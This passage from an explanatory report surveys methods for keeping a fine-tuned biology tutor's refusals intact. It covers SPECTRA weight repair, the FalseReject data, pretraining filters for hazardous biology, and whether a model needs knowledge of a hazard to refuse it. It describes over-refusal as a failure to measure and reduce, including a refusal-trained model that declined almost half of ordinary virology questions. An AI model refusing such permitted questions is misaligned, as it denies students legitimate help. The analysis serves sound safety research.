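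### Repairing the finished model

If the tutor has already lost some refusals, the group may be able to restore them without retraining. SPECTRA, a repair method by Chhabra and colleagues, edits the fine-tuned model's weights using information from the original chat model.

The team first finds a refusal direction, r, in the original model. They run 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts through the model and record its internal activity at many layers and token positions. For each layer and position, they subtract the average activity for harmless prompts from the average for harmful prompts. They then use 32 more prompts of each kind to choose the difference that most strongly controls refusals, and scale it to a length of 1 to get r.

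The second step finds the part of the fine-tuned model's weights that is most active on harmful prompts. A weight matrix W turns an input x into an output h = Wx. The team collects the outputs for a set of harmful prompts, then finds the directions where those outputs are strongest using singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the main directions in a table of numbers. Π is the projection onto those directions, and W̃ = ΠW is the part of W that produces outputs along them.

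The last step changes the weights:

W′ = W + α r rᵀ W̃

For any prompt, the new output is therefore:

h′ = h + α (rᵀΠh) r

Π keeps the part of h that resembles the output for a harmful prompt. Multiplying by rᵀ measures how much of that part already points towards refusal, and the update adds a proportional amount of r, scaled by α.

A two-dimensional example shows why this hardly affects most benign prompts. Let the refusal direction be r = (1, 0), and suppose harmful prompts produce outputs along u = (0.8, 0.6). Projecting h onto u gives Πh = (u · h)u. The example uses α = 0.5, much larger than the values of up to 0.1 used in the real models.

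| Prompt | Output h | u · h | Πh | Push towards refusal | New output h′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | (4, 3) | 5 | (4, 3) | 0.5 × 4 = 2 | (6, 3) |
| Benign | (−3, 4.5) | 0.3 | (0.24, 0.18) | 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.12 | (−2.88, 4.5) |

The benign output barely changes because it is nearly perpendicular to u. Without the projection, the update would have changed it by 0.5 × (−3) = −1.5.

Real models have thousands of dimensions, and the separation is less clean. In the Llama models, Π kept between about half and three-quarters of the 4,096 available directions, so a randomly oriented output would keep at least half its squared length. The equation alone therefore doesn't guarantee that the update will leave benign prompts unaffected. Chhabra and colleagues measured the effect directly in the medical Llama model. At the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts its reply, the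 update was much stronger for harmful prompts than for harmless ones.

They also tried the fine-tuned model's own refusal direction, but the original model's direction worked better. Their analysis suggests that after fine-tuning, earlier layers send a weaker refusal signal to the layer they edited, and that the update strengthens the signal when it arrives.

The team repaired five publicly available models. The table shows the share of harmful requests that received unsafe replies before and after the repair.

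| Fine-tuned model | Plain requests | Harsher test | Requests from the model's own field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medical | 0% → 0% | 18.4% → 9.6% | 28.8% → 11.6% |
| Llama 2, legal | 0% → 0% | 29.6% → 23.2% | 17.0% → 6.5% |
| Llama 2, financial | 0% → 0% | 29.0% → 29.0% | 8.5% → 7.1% |
| Gemma 2, medical | 1% → 0% | 9.4% → 5.6% | 20.0% → 5.4% |
| Gemma 2, financial | 21% → 0% | 49.2% → 16.0% | 71.8% → 7.0% |

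Before the repair, none of the three Llama models gave unsafe replies to plain requests, so the repair could not improve that measure. But all three answered some harmful requests from their own fields. The repair reduced these unsafe replies considerably in the medical and legal models, while the financial model gave only about two fewer across 142 requests. The repair restored the most refusals in the Gemma financial model, which had also lost the most.

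The results for each model's own field are the most useful for a biology tutor, because SPECTRA reduced unsafe medical replies without using any medical safety data. The results for plain requests are weaker evidence, because those requests come from AdvBench, which also supplied some of the prompts used to find r, and the team tuned α and the number of directions separately for each model. The comparison also leaves out the original chat models' scores, so it can't show whether the repair fully restored refusals.

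Medical accuracy stayed the same on PubMedQA and MedMCQA. Legal and financial results ranged from a loss of about two points on one legal task to a gain of 3.3 points on a financial test. These changes are small enough that the repair probably had little effect on what the models knew.

### How protection turns into over-refusal

Each of these methods could also make a tutor refuse harmless questions. In the two-dimensional example, suppose a harmless virology question shares enough vocabulary with hazardous requests to produce the output (3, 3). Its projection onto u is (3.36, 2.52), so SPECTRA pushes it towards refusal by 1.68, almost as much as it pushes the harmful prompt.

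Chhabra and colleagues tested for over-refusal on 1,000 ordinary Alpaca instructions. SPECTRA changed the false refusal rate by between −0.8 and +1.3 percentage points, whereas an older method that adds a refusal direction to the model's activity raised it by an average of 94 points. SPECTRA is more selective, but most Alpaca instructions don't resemble hazardous requests, and Alpaca also supplied the harmless prompts used to calculate r. Questions about viral replication would be a much harder test.

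RefusalGuard could preserve the original chat model's mistaken refusals. If that model refuses harmless questions about viruses, the penalty may prevent training on the textbooks from correcting this. DataShield could also lead to over-refusal, because removing the most compliant answers may leave too few examples of the model answering freely. Neither paper reports a test for over-refusal.

Mixing refusal examples into biology training data can make a model refuse harmless questions. Lee and colleagues' refusal-trained model declined almost half of the ordinary virology questions. The training data therefore needs similar but harmless requests, with answers.

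Zhang, Xu and colleagues built FalseReject to provide examples of that kind. They extracted people, places, objects and concepts from existing harmful prompts and had a language model use them to write requests that sound dangerous but are harmless. A second model judged whether each request was safe, and the first model used that feedback to revise the wording. The team kept a request only if at least one model from a test group refused it and a final check found it harmless. FalseReject contains about 15,000 training examples and 1,100 test requests across 44 categories. Human reviewers checked the test set.

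Each training answer first distinguishes the safe and unsafe readings of the request, then responds to the safe one in full. It then explains why the unsafe reading is risky and suggests that the user clarify or ask a professional. It ends by briefly repeating the need for caution.

Adding 1,300 FalseReject training examples to 12,000 from Tulu-3 raised the share of FalseReject test requests that Llama 3 8B answered usefully from 57.4% to 98.8%. The model still handled at least 95% of harmful requests safely on every benchmark. On OR-Bench-Hard-1K, an over-refusal test from another team, its score rose from 44.6% to 64.7%. That rise is a better guide to how well the training carries over, because FalseReject's test requests come from the same process as its training examples, and its scoring counts cautious partial answers as successes, which favours a model trained to write them.

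Most biology students don't need answers in that style. A student who asks which cells control Epstein–Barr virus should get the answer without a discussion of possible misuse. The group could save the four-part format for ambiguous requests and take harmless questions with plain answers from its virology textbooks. It would also need some requests that call for a firm refusal, since FalseReject trains the model not to refuse ambiguous requests outright.

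### Choosing a method for the tutor

The practical differences between the methods are large, although their results come from different models and tests and can't support a ranking.

| Method | Extra data | Reported or likely cost | Effect on domain accuracy | Biology tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataShield | 100 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a compliant answer | Half an hour on one GPU to score 10,000 examples | Not reported | No |
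| Mixing in FalseReject | 1,300 examples for every 12,000 others | About 11% more training examples | Not tested in a specialist field; MMLU changed little or rose slightly for Llama 3 8B | No separate result |
| RefusalGuard | Prompts for finding the original model's refusal directions | Finding the directions, then training with an added penalty | 1.7 points lower on MedQA than ordinary LoRA | No; medical training only |
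| SPECTRA | 160 harmful and 160 harmless prompts, plus harmful prompts for finding the active weights | No retraining, but some tuning for each model | No change on two medical tests | Biomedical accuracy on PubMedQA, but no biology refusals |

Lee and colleagues did test refusals on biology questions, but their method marks hazardous text during training and needs the model to learn it.

Mixing in safety examples is probably the easiest way for the university group to start. It works with ordinary fine-tuning software, and the group can read every example before using it. DataShield would be a reasonable addition if the course can spare the flagged questions. RefusalGuard requires changes to the training code, which may be hard to justify if ordinary LoRA barely affects the chosen model.

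SPECTRA makes more sense as a repair than as a precaution, because the group can apply it to a copy of the tutor and discard the copy if it performs badly. The group should test the original and the repaired copy on hazardous biology prompts, harmless virology questions and the course exam. It should keep the repaired copy only if that copy refuses more of the hazardous prompts, still answers the harmless questions and does as well on the exam.

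## Filtering hazardous biology out of the training corpus

Protecting a tutor's refusals doesn't change what the tutor knows. If the original developer trained its model on papers about dangerous viruses, the university group's tutor inherits that knowledge. A developer assembling a new corpus can find and remove such papers before training begins.

The developer must first define what to remove, then collect labelled examples. It also needs a program that recognises similar text, and a cut-off for how suspicious a document must look before it is removed. The developer must then replace the removed text with other text so that the filtered model trains on the same amount. Finally, the developer trains matched models on the filtered and original corpora and compares what they know.

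### Defining the target

O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio to define what to filter out. They took its forget set as examples of proxy knowledge and its retain set, 66,360 papers on general biology, as examples of what to keep. The forget set includes papers that the test's question writers used, so a filter built from it could lower WMDP-Bio scores while missing hazardous topics that the test doesn't cover.

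A developer can also define in writing what to filter. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic used a "constitution" that describes the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material to flag. A written definition is easy to revise, but the model applying it has to decide borderline cases.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove medicine and keep the rest of biology. They chose medicine instead of hazardous material because their models were too small to show any dangerous ability. They based the boundary mostly on the topics in the medical exams they used as tests. Virology, immunology and human physiology count as medicine, while epidemiology, psychiatry and non-medical genetics don't. By this definition, the filter should remove a page about the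 cells that control Epstein–Barr virus and keep one about how an epidemic spreads.

Labelled examples also have to resemble the text the filter will screen. The WMDP-Bio collections consist almost entirely of scientific papers, but the same knowledge can appear on the web in lecture notes, news stories or exam questions. O'Brien and colleagues therefore used a language model to rewrite every proxy paper, and a sample of the general ones, in those other forms, and a larger model to label about 75,000 web documents. They trained their classifier on 198,184 documents in total, about a third of which contained proxy knowledge.

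### Why an accurate filter removes so much harmless biology

In a real corpus, the hazardous share is far smaller than a third. In a hypothetical corpus of one million documents, 1,000 are hazardous, 49,000 are harmless biology and 950,000 are about other subjects. A classifier scores each document, and the developer is considering three cut-offs.

| Cut-off | Hazardous documents removed | Harmless biology removed | Other text removed | Hazardous share of what is removed |
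|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 980 | 9,800 | 4,750 | 6% |
| Medium | 900 | 2,450 | 950 | 21% |
| High | 600 | 245 | 95 | 64% |

At the medium cut-off, out of a million documents, the classifier misses 100 hazardous ones and wrongly removes 3,400 harmless ones, so it is right 99.65% of the time. But nearly four in five of the documents it removes are harmless, and most of those are about biology.

The last column is the filter's precision, which depends on how common the target is:

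precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Here π is the hazardous share of the corpus, r is the share of hazardous documents that the filter catches (its recall), and f is the share of harmless documents that it removes by mistake. At the medium cut-off, π is 0.001, r is 0.9 and f is about 0.0034, which gives a precision of 0.21. If hazardous documents were ten times as common, the same classifier would have a precision of 0.73. Precision measured on a test set with many hazardous documents is therefore a poor guide to precision on the real corpus.

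The filter's mistakes are also concentrated in subjects close to the hazardous material. Suppose 2,000 of the harmless biology documents are ordinary virology, and the medium cut-off removes 1,000 of them. Virology then loses half of its documents, while biology as a whole loses 5%.

The share of documents removed can overstate how much knowledge a model loses. Thousands of pages explain how T cells recognise an infected cell, and a model trained without 5% of them will still learn it. But the model may not learn a harmless finding that appears in only three virology papers if the filter removes all three.

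The choice of cut-off depends on which mistake is worse. If p is the probability that a document is hazardous, M is the cost of keeping a hazardous document and B is the cost of losing a harmless one, removal makes sense when p × M exceeds (1 − p) × B. This means:

remove if p > B / (B + M)

A developer who thinks missing one hazardous document is as bad as losing 99 harmless ones should remove any document whose probability of being hazardous is above 0.01. O'Brien and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.0105, though they chose it because it removed about 5% of their annealing documents. Chen and colleagues used 0.939. A classifier's scores need not match true probabilities, and a score of 0.9 from one classifier may mean the same as 0.1 from another, so the higher cut-off doesn't show that Chen and colleagues' filter was more lenient.

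### Keywords first, then a classifier

Running even a small classifier over hundreds of millions of documents takes a lot of computation, so O'Brien and colleagues began with a list of keywords. They used Llama 3.3 70B to extract scientific terms from 15,231 proxy papers, choosing terms that rarely occur in general text, and then to check that each term was relevant to biological risk. They dropped terms that were too common in the general biology papers, which left 6,178 terms. The filter flagged any document that contained at least two of them.

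The published sample of terms includes "memory b cells", "interferon response", "inactivated vaccine" and "bioinformatics". A textbook page on how the body controls Epstein–Barr virus could easily contain two of these. In tests, the list caught 98% of proxy documents, and its precision, the share of flagged documents that were proxies, was between 44% and 58%. Neither figure measures precision on the web. Proxies were much more common in the test data than on the web, which makes precision look too high. However, the test set that gave the lower figure also included web pages chosen because the list had already flagged them, which makes that figure look too low.

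The list flagged 8.42% of the 410 million pretraining documents, or about 35 million. The classifier then reviewed the flagged documents, and those scoring above 0.5 made up 0.94% of all pretraining documents. If a score above 0.5 means that a document probably contains proxy knowledge, only roughly one in nine flagged documents probably did.

The classifier was a fine-tuned version of ModernBERT, a small model built for analysing text. It read long documents in chunks and rejected a document if any chunk scored above the cut-off. The strong filter used only the keyword list and removed every document the list flagged, which was 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of annealing documents. The weak filter treated the pretraining data in the same way but used the classifier to review flagged annealing documents, which lowered the share of annealing documents removed to 4.96%.

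The team filled the gap in the annealing data under the weak filter with documents that the keyword list had flagged but the classifier had cleared. This kept the amount of scientific text about the same. Otherwise, a filtered model might have less knowledge of biology simply because it was trained on less scientific text. In pretraining, the team repeated a small part of the filtered models' smaller datasets so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

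Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of annealing data. The team included an unusually large share of science in the annealing data so that the unfiltered model would learn enough for a filter to make a measurable difference. The general average in the table covers MMLU and three tests of common sense and reading.

| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | WMDP-Bio, 868 questions | WMDP-Bio, options hidden | MMLU | General average |
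|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Keywords | Keywords (strong filter) | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Keywords | Keywords and classifier (weak filter) | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% | 56.2% |

After correction for chance, the model with the weak filter kept half of the unfiltered model's knowledge on the 868 questions, where guessing is easier, and 16% with the options hidden. The model with the strong filter kept 58% on the 868 questions and none with the options hidden.

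The small differences between filters are harder to interpret, because the team trained only one model for each row. Nearly all of the weak filter's gain in the general average comes from a rise from 47.1% to 54.1% on one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. Removing virology is unlikely to improve that skill directly, so either the replacement text helped or scores vary considerably from run to run.

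The MMLU results show a more plausible pattern. Both models whose annealing data was filtered by the keyword list alone lost about 1.7 points, while those whose annealing data was also reviewed by a classifier lost 0.1 and 1.0. Annealing data has a large effect for its size, so removing it carelessly could well do more damage. A developer who can classify only part of the training data might therefore start with the annealing data.

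Filtering itself took little compute. The version that used the most added 0.83% to the compute for training one model, and about half of that was used to generate training examples for the classifier. That figure excludes the keyword search, which runs on ordinary processors. Testing whether a filter works takes far more compute, because each comparison requires training another model. The compute contract that covered all of the project's pretraining came to $476,000.

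O'Brien and colleagues had expected a filter that discarded almost a tenth of the data to do more harm. In their summary of the project, they conclude that developers should generally worry more about removing too little than too much. This is reasonable for the broad abilities in the table, but less well supported for harmless virology, because they left it out of their measure of benign biology and a filter of this kind is likely to make most of its mistakes there.

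### A 33% reduction of 2.9 points

Chen and colleagues report that their filter reduced harmful knowledge by 33%. They trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered. To give both the same number of documents, they drew the filtered set from a larger pool. The models answered multiple-choice questions from WMDP on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics. The unfiltered model scored 33.7% and the filtered one 30.8%, each ±0.4 percentage points.

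The fall is 2.9 points, or about three questions in every 100. The larger figure is corrected for chance:

1 − (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 1 − 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.33

Both numbers are correct. With the same correction, the unfiltered model scored about 12% and the filtered model about 8%, so filtering removed about a third of the little knowledge the unfiltered model had.

If the margins of 0.4 are standard errors, the 95% range for the reduction is about 22% to 44%. The team also compared several cut-offs on these tests before choosing one, which may have made the result slightly too favourable. A real effect is still likely, but the result is weak evidence of what the same filter would do to a model that started at 80%.

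At the selected cut-off, the filtered model showed no significant drop in performance on MMLU's chemistry and biology questions, on the rest of MMLU, or in predicting prose and code. Mathematics results were noisier, worsening at some cut-offs and improving at others. More aggressive filtering mainly reduced performance in chemistry and biology, the harmless subjects closest to the material being removed.

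O'Brien and colleagues found larger reductions, but the results aren't directly comparable. Their unfiltered model started 18 points above chance on the 868 questions, compared with 8.7 points for the Anthropic model, and their test covered only biology.

### When a better classifier makes a worse filter

Before they trained any models, Chen and colleagues compared six ways of detecting harmful documents:

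- a small language model fine-tuned on labelled examples
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, with the constitution in its prompt
- a comparison between an ordinary model and one fine-tuned on harmful text, which flags a document if the specialised model predicts it much better
- the same comparison, with harmful documents in the prompt instead of fine-tuning
- FastText, a simple classifier based on words and pairs of words
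- a search for names from a list of sensitive terms

The team had no labelled documents to test these on, so they generated some. Claude's answers to MMLU science questions served as harmless documents. For the harmful ones, they used answers to WMDP questions from a version of Claude without refusal training. They scored every method except the list of names by F1, which combines precision and recall:

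F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Claude with the constitution scored highest at 0.96, followed by the small fine-tuned model at 0.94. Running Claude over the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so the team scanned everything with the small model and tested Claude as an additional step. Filtering with the small model alone lowered the trained models' scores on the harmful questions. Adding Claude made the filter worse, and models trained on the resulting data scored slightly higher on those questions than models trained with no filter. Adding the list of names did not consistently help.

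Chen and colleagues suggest that the generated documents were too unlike the real corpus. Claude's answer to an exam question is short, tidy and about one thing, while a web page may mention a relevant fact within a long discussion of something else. They also suspect that harm is hard to define in a prompt, whereas a fine-tuned model can learn finer distinctions from examples.

The order of the steps may also have contributed. If Claude was used to check documents the small model had flagged, it could only return documents to the corpus, and each mistake would have restored harmful text. A lead of 0.02 on artificial documents would do little to prevent such mistakes.

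Rathi and Radford, by contrast, found that classifiers with higher scores made better filters. They set each classifier to remove exactly 20% of the tokens, so that none had an advantage from removing more. They also tested their classifiers on web documents from the collection they used for pretraining. The two results are compatible if a classifier's score is a useful guide only when the test documents resemble the corpus. A developer should therefore have experts label a sample from its own corpus, with extra documents from near the cut-off, before choosing a classifier.

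### Removing words instead of documents

A document filter keeps or removes a whole page, even if only one paragraph is a problem. Rathi and Radford's document classifier for medical text flagged 18% of documents, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. The documents it kept also contained some medical text, because only 23% of all documents had no medical tokens.

Researchers tested two ways of filtering individual tokens. With *masking*, the model reads medical words as context but doesn't learn to predict them. With *removal*, a placeholder replaces each medical word, so the model never sees the word. Masking keeps sentences intact, but the model may still learn something about medicine from reading the medical words. Removal prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

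Labelling individual words by hand would take too long, so Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, many of which match recognisable topics. They found about 600 medical features and marked a token as medical if at least two of them were unusually active. They then marked neighbouring tokens with some medical activity, to cover whole phrases such as "insert the catheter". Running the autoencoder on the full corpus would have taken too much compute, so they used its labels to train a 224-million-parameter classifier.

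The comparison used models with 521 million parameters, trained on data with 3% to 50% of the tokens filtered out. For the same loss of medical knowledge, token filtering did less damage to the models' knowledge of biology than document filtering.

They then trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and expressed the effect of filtering as a compute slowdown:

slowdown = compute used by the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

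For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token removal. In training of this kind, compute grows roughly with the square of a model's size. The document-filtered model therefore predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters, and the token-filtered model about as well as an unfiltered one with 22 million. The smallest unfiltered model the team trained had 61 million parameters, so the 7,000-fold figure appears to rely on extrapolating below that size.

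The measure also favours token filtering, since that method directly stops the model from learning to predict medical words. The two approaches were closer on multiple-choice medical exams. All the filtered models scored near chance on two such exams, although token filtering lowered scores further on one of them and on MMLU's medical subjects. Token filtering also slightly reduced biology scores but did not affect other subjects.

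The difference was clearer in written answers. On common health questions, correctness scores fell by a factor of at least ten with token filtering, and by less with document filtering. When asked how adults get botulism, the unfiltered model gave the right bacterium and contaminated food. The document-filtered model's answer also mentioned food, but listed *Salmonella* and other bacteria as the cause. The answer from the model trained with masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media. All three answers were fluent, and none was a refusal.

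Masking that began only after 40% of training was about ten times less effective than masking from the start. A developer therefore can't leave hazardous papers in the pretraining data and expect to make up for it by filtering the annealing data.

Rathi and Radford also deliberately reversed some of an accurate classifier's labels and found that even a small increase in errors made the filter much weaker. A developer can compensate for a poor classifier by lowering the cut-off, so that the filter removes more text, and training a larger model, which can learn the wanted subjects from what remains. But the lower cut-off still removes some knowledge of those subjects.

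Token filtering may be harder for hazardous biology than for medicine. Medical text is common on the web and has a distinctive vocabulary, so there are plenty of examples to train a classifier on, and a few words are often enough to identify one. Hazardous passages are rare and may consist of ordinary laboratory terms that are hazardous only in combination. Word-level labels can also easily go wrong in virology. The automatic scoring that Lee and colleagues used, for example, marked a textbook list of immune cells as hazardous.

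### How precise can a filter be?

Researchers disagree about whether a developer can remove knowledge relevant to biological weapons without losing much related biology. The published experiments give some reason for optimism. The weak filter in *Deep Ignorance* hardly changed the MMLU score, and Chen and colleagues saw no significant loss in harmless chemistry and biology.

Anthropic later decided that filtering was not the right approach to chemical and biological weapons, and an employee who works on preventing misuse explained why on social media. The employee said that removing only directly relevant material had relatively small effects, and that broader filtering gave mixed results. Going further would probably have meant removing a very wide range of biology and chemistry, making the models much less useful to scientists. The employee also expected filtering to matter less as models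 do more of their own research with search tools.

That account came without figures, so other researchers can't tell how good the filter was, how large the models were, or how much harmless knowledge the models lost. It also leaves open whether the company replaced the removed documents with related harmless ones, as *Deep Ignorance* did for its annealing data. If it didn't, doing so might have prevented some of the damage to the models' knowledge of biology.

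Both accounts could be accurate because they apply different standards. A fall of 2.9 points is encouraging as an experimental result but relatively small. The published studies test whether a filter lowers scores on textbook-style questions. A company deciding whether to release a powerful model needs to know whether the model can still give practical help, and half of the original proxy knowledge might be too much.

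Some researchers have also cited negative results at OpenAI as evidence against filtering, but little about those results is public. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed developers' statements in August 2025 and listed OpenAI among several companies that had mentioned filtering harmful content from pretraining data. According to their review, none of the companies gave precise details of what they removed, how much they removed or how they judged success. The statements are evidence that OpenAI used filters, but they include no measured failure to compare with the published experiments.

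Model size may explain part of the disagreement. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as their models grew, but their largest had only 1.8 billion parameters. They warn that the trend could reverse if much larger models can learn a dangerous skill from the few documents a filter misses. To test this, a developer could train pairs of models at several sizes, identical except that one model in each pair has its data passed through the same filter, and score virology separately from the rest of biology. If the filter is precise and the trend continues, the gap in proxy knowledge between the paired models should grow with size while the gap in ordinary virology stays small.

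## Whether a model must know a hazard to refuse it well

Some researchers think a model that never learned about a hazard may be worse at refusing requests about it. If they are right, a developer who filters out papers on dangerous viruses also weakens the refusals meant to protect against any hazardous knowledge the filter missed. The model might also refuse harmless virology questions because it can't tell them from hazardous ones.

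The argument has three steps:

1. To refuse hazardous requests and still answer harmless ones, a model has to tell them apart.
2. To tell them apart, it has to have learned about the hazard.
3. Filtering removes the text it would have learned from, so a filtered model refuses less precisely.

Lee and colleagues defend a strong version of this argument, that a model refuses more precisely the better it knows the answers it must withhold.

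To refuse precisely, a model must tell hazardous requests from harmless ones, and how much it has to know to do so depends on how similar the requests are. A hospital receptionist can tell that a question is medical without knowing the answer, but it may take a virologist to decide which of two questions about the same virus is hazardous. A model could also learn the difference from examples during refusal training, even if pretraining taught it nothing about the hazard.

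### Toxic text and the origin of the argument

The first evidence for this argument came from research on toxic language, such as insults and threats. For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each to compare ways of choosing data. For some models, they removed documents that an automatic classifier had scored as toxic. Those models were less likely to produce toxic text, but they were also worse at identifying it, even after the team had fine-tuned every model on labelled examples.

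Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, proposed an explanation. A language model represents more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so some concepts have to overlap. The team measured the overlap, or entanglement, of concept i as:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all other concepts j

Here vᵢ is the unit-length direction that represents concept i in the model's internal activity. A value near 1 means that the concept is entangled with another, so changing it also changes the other. In a tiny model trained on artificial sequences, rare kinds of sequence were more entangled than common ones, and adding examples reduced their entanglement. Suppressing toxicity in a model could therefore disturb unrelated abilities if toxicity is rare in its filtered training corpus.

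The team then trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive content. The 4chan posts made up between 0% and 25% of each version's training data. Afterwards the team tried several ways of making the models less toxic, including steering and DPO. Steering shifts a model's internal activity away from toxicity as it generates text. DPO trains a model on pairs of replies so that it becomes more likely to produce one than the other.

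| Training data | Later treatment | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% toxic | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Clean | Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% toxic | Weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Clean | Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% toxic | Strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |
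| Clean | DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| 10% toxic | DPO | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

Lower numbers are better in the last three columns. Without treatment, the model trained on toxic posts was more toxic than the clean model. After weak steering, it was much less toxic than the clean model, and its loss was almost the same. Strong steering made it even less toxic, but raised its loss more than it raised the clean model's. After supervised fine-tuning, the model trained on toxic posts was only slightly less toxic than the clean model (37.6 against 39.3 on ToxiGen). When the share of toxic posts rose above 10%, the benefit of steering began to shrink.

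These are large effects on tone, but the evidence about recognition and refusal is weaker. Simple classifiers that detect toxicity from the models' internal activity were on average only about one percentage point more accurate for the model trained with 25% toxic data than for the clean one. In the experiment closest to refusal, Li, Chen and colleagues used an automated attack to draw harmful replies from strongly steered models. The attack succeeded on 46% of prompts with the clean model and 38.5% with the model trained on toxic data. With 200 prompts, that gap is about 1.5 standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

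Toxicity also differs from hazardous biology in that it is largely a manner of writing. A model trained without abusive posts has still seen nearly all the words they contain. Making a model less toxic means stopping it from doing something it can do. A model trained without hazardous biology may have no useful answer to withhold, and the words in a hazardous request may be unfamiliar to it.

### Refusals before refusal training

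Models can pick up some refusal behaviour during pretraining. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, gave 100 harmful requests to three base models. The base models refused 48% of them on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions. Both groups refused about 3% of harmless requests.

Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B came out after ChatGPT, so their training text may have included ChatGPT's refusals. That can't explain why LLaMA 1 7B refused about half the requests, because its web data predates ChatGPT. Its refusals were short and blunt. When Kissane and colleagues strengthened the activity associated with refusing, the model often replied that it didn't understand the request or was incapable of helping. They call these replies "incompetent refusals". A commenter on the post reports that Pythia 12B, another older model, refused 13% of requests.

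These results come from old models, and small changes to the prompt can change a base model's refusal rate a lot. The results still suggest that a model learns something about declining requests by training on ordinary text, perhaps from stories and conversations in which people say no. A filter aimed at virology papers would leave nearly all of that text in place. But it might remove the knowledge a model needs to decide that a particular virology question calls for a refusal.

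### Refusing questions about unseen material

Rathi and Radford tested this directly with four chat models they had trained, each with 1.8 billion parameters. One had trained on the full corpus, one on a corpus without medical documents, and two on corpora in which a filter either masked or removed individual medical words.

Each model then received the same refusal training. The examples paired commonly searched health questions with one-sentence refusals, and general instructions from Alpaca with normal answers. The health questions were harmless stand-ins for hazardous ones. Rathi and Radford tested the models on held-out questions and repeated the training with three random seeds.

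| What the filter did | Refusals of health questions | Refusals of general instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Removed medical words | Twice the unfiltered model's rate | No notable increase |
| Masked medical words | Slightly below the unfiltered model's rate | None |
| Removed medical documents | Only slightly above its rate for general instructions | Nearly as high as for health questions |

Filtering training data does not always harm refusal. The model trained with medical words removed had the least medical knowledge, yet it learned the intended refusal rule better than the unfiltered model did. The document-filtered model refused indiscriminately, as would be expected if refusing well required knowledge of the hazard.

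Rathi and Radford suggest that the model with words removed had an easier task because it only had to distinguish words it had seen in training from words it had not. A health question contains many words that a placeholder had replaced throughout pretraining, so they stand out. Toxic text lacks this signal because its words also appear elsewhere. The model trained with masking had read the medical words as context and gained no advantage over the unfiltered model, which fits this account.

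The account doesn't fully explain the document-filtered model. The documents its filter kept contained some medical words, so the signal should have been weaker, but the unfiltered model was trained on far more of them and still answered general instructions. The document-filtered model could also still recognise medicine, since a simple classifier could separate medical from non-medical words using its internal activity almost as well as with the unfiltered model's.

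In a second experiment, Rathi and Radford trained the models to produce a single refusal symbol instead of a sentence. The document-filtered model then refused few general instructions, and it refused health questions only slightly less often than the unfiltered model did. Its earlier failure may therefore have had more to do with learning when to write a refusal than with recognising the subject. Similarly, Guo and colleagues found that after harmless fine-tuning, models apparently still recognised harmful requests but no longer refused them.

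The test also set an easy boundary, because health questions are far from most general instructions and the team had removed medical questions from the Alpaca set. A model could score perfectly by refusing anything with unfamiliar vocabulary. The team did not test whether the models also refused questions about ordinary biology, the harmless subject closest to medicine.

Unfamiliarity is much less useful for telling topics apart within a filtered subject. Rathi and Radford tried to separate neurology papers from papers on infectious disease using the internal activity of models with 61 million parameters. Both topics were equally unfamiliar to the token-filtered models, which did substantially worse than the unfiltered model, although they could still distinguish either topic from non-medical text. Larger models might do better, since the gap between filtered and unfiltered models in recognising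 medicine as a whole shrank with size, but Rathi and Radford did not report the neurology comparison for larger models.

The passages a filter removes from biology training data could determine which questions the model refuses. If the filter removes only hazardous passages, unfamiliarity might help the model refuse questions about them. But if it also removes half of ordinary virology, a question about the cells that control Epstein–Barr virus may be as unfamiliar to the model as a hazardous one. The model would then refuse both or answer both, probably badly.

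### Teaching the answer and the refusal together

In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee and colleagues instead propose Token Inoculation, in which the developer keeps the hazardous material and trains the model to use it only when a special marker is present.

The training has two stages. During continued pretraining, a program inserts the marker before each sentence it scores as hazardous, which was 40.5% of the sentences in the biology forget set. Fine-tuning then uses 2,000 questions about the same material. With the marker, the model learns to give the answer. For 500 of those questions, it also learns to refuse when the marker is absent. In simplified form, fine-tuning on the hazardous questions minimises:

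L = −Σ log P(refusal | q) − Σ log P(answer | q, m)

Here q is a question and m is the marker. The developer leaves the marker out when serving the public, so the model should refuse hazardous questions. Lee and colleagues argue that learning the answer lets the model base its refusal on the specific information requested instead of the question's general subject.

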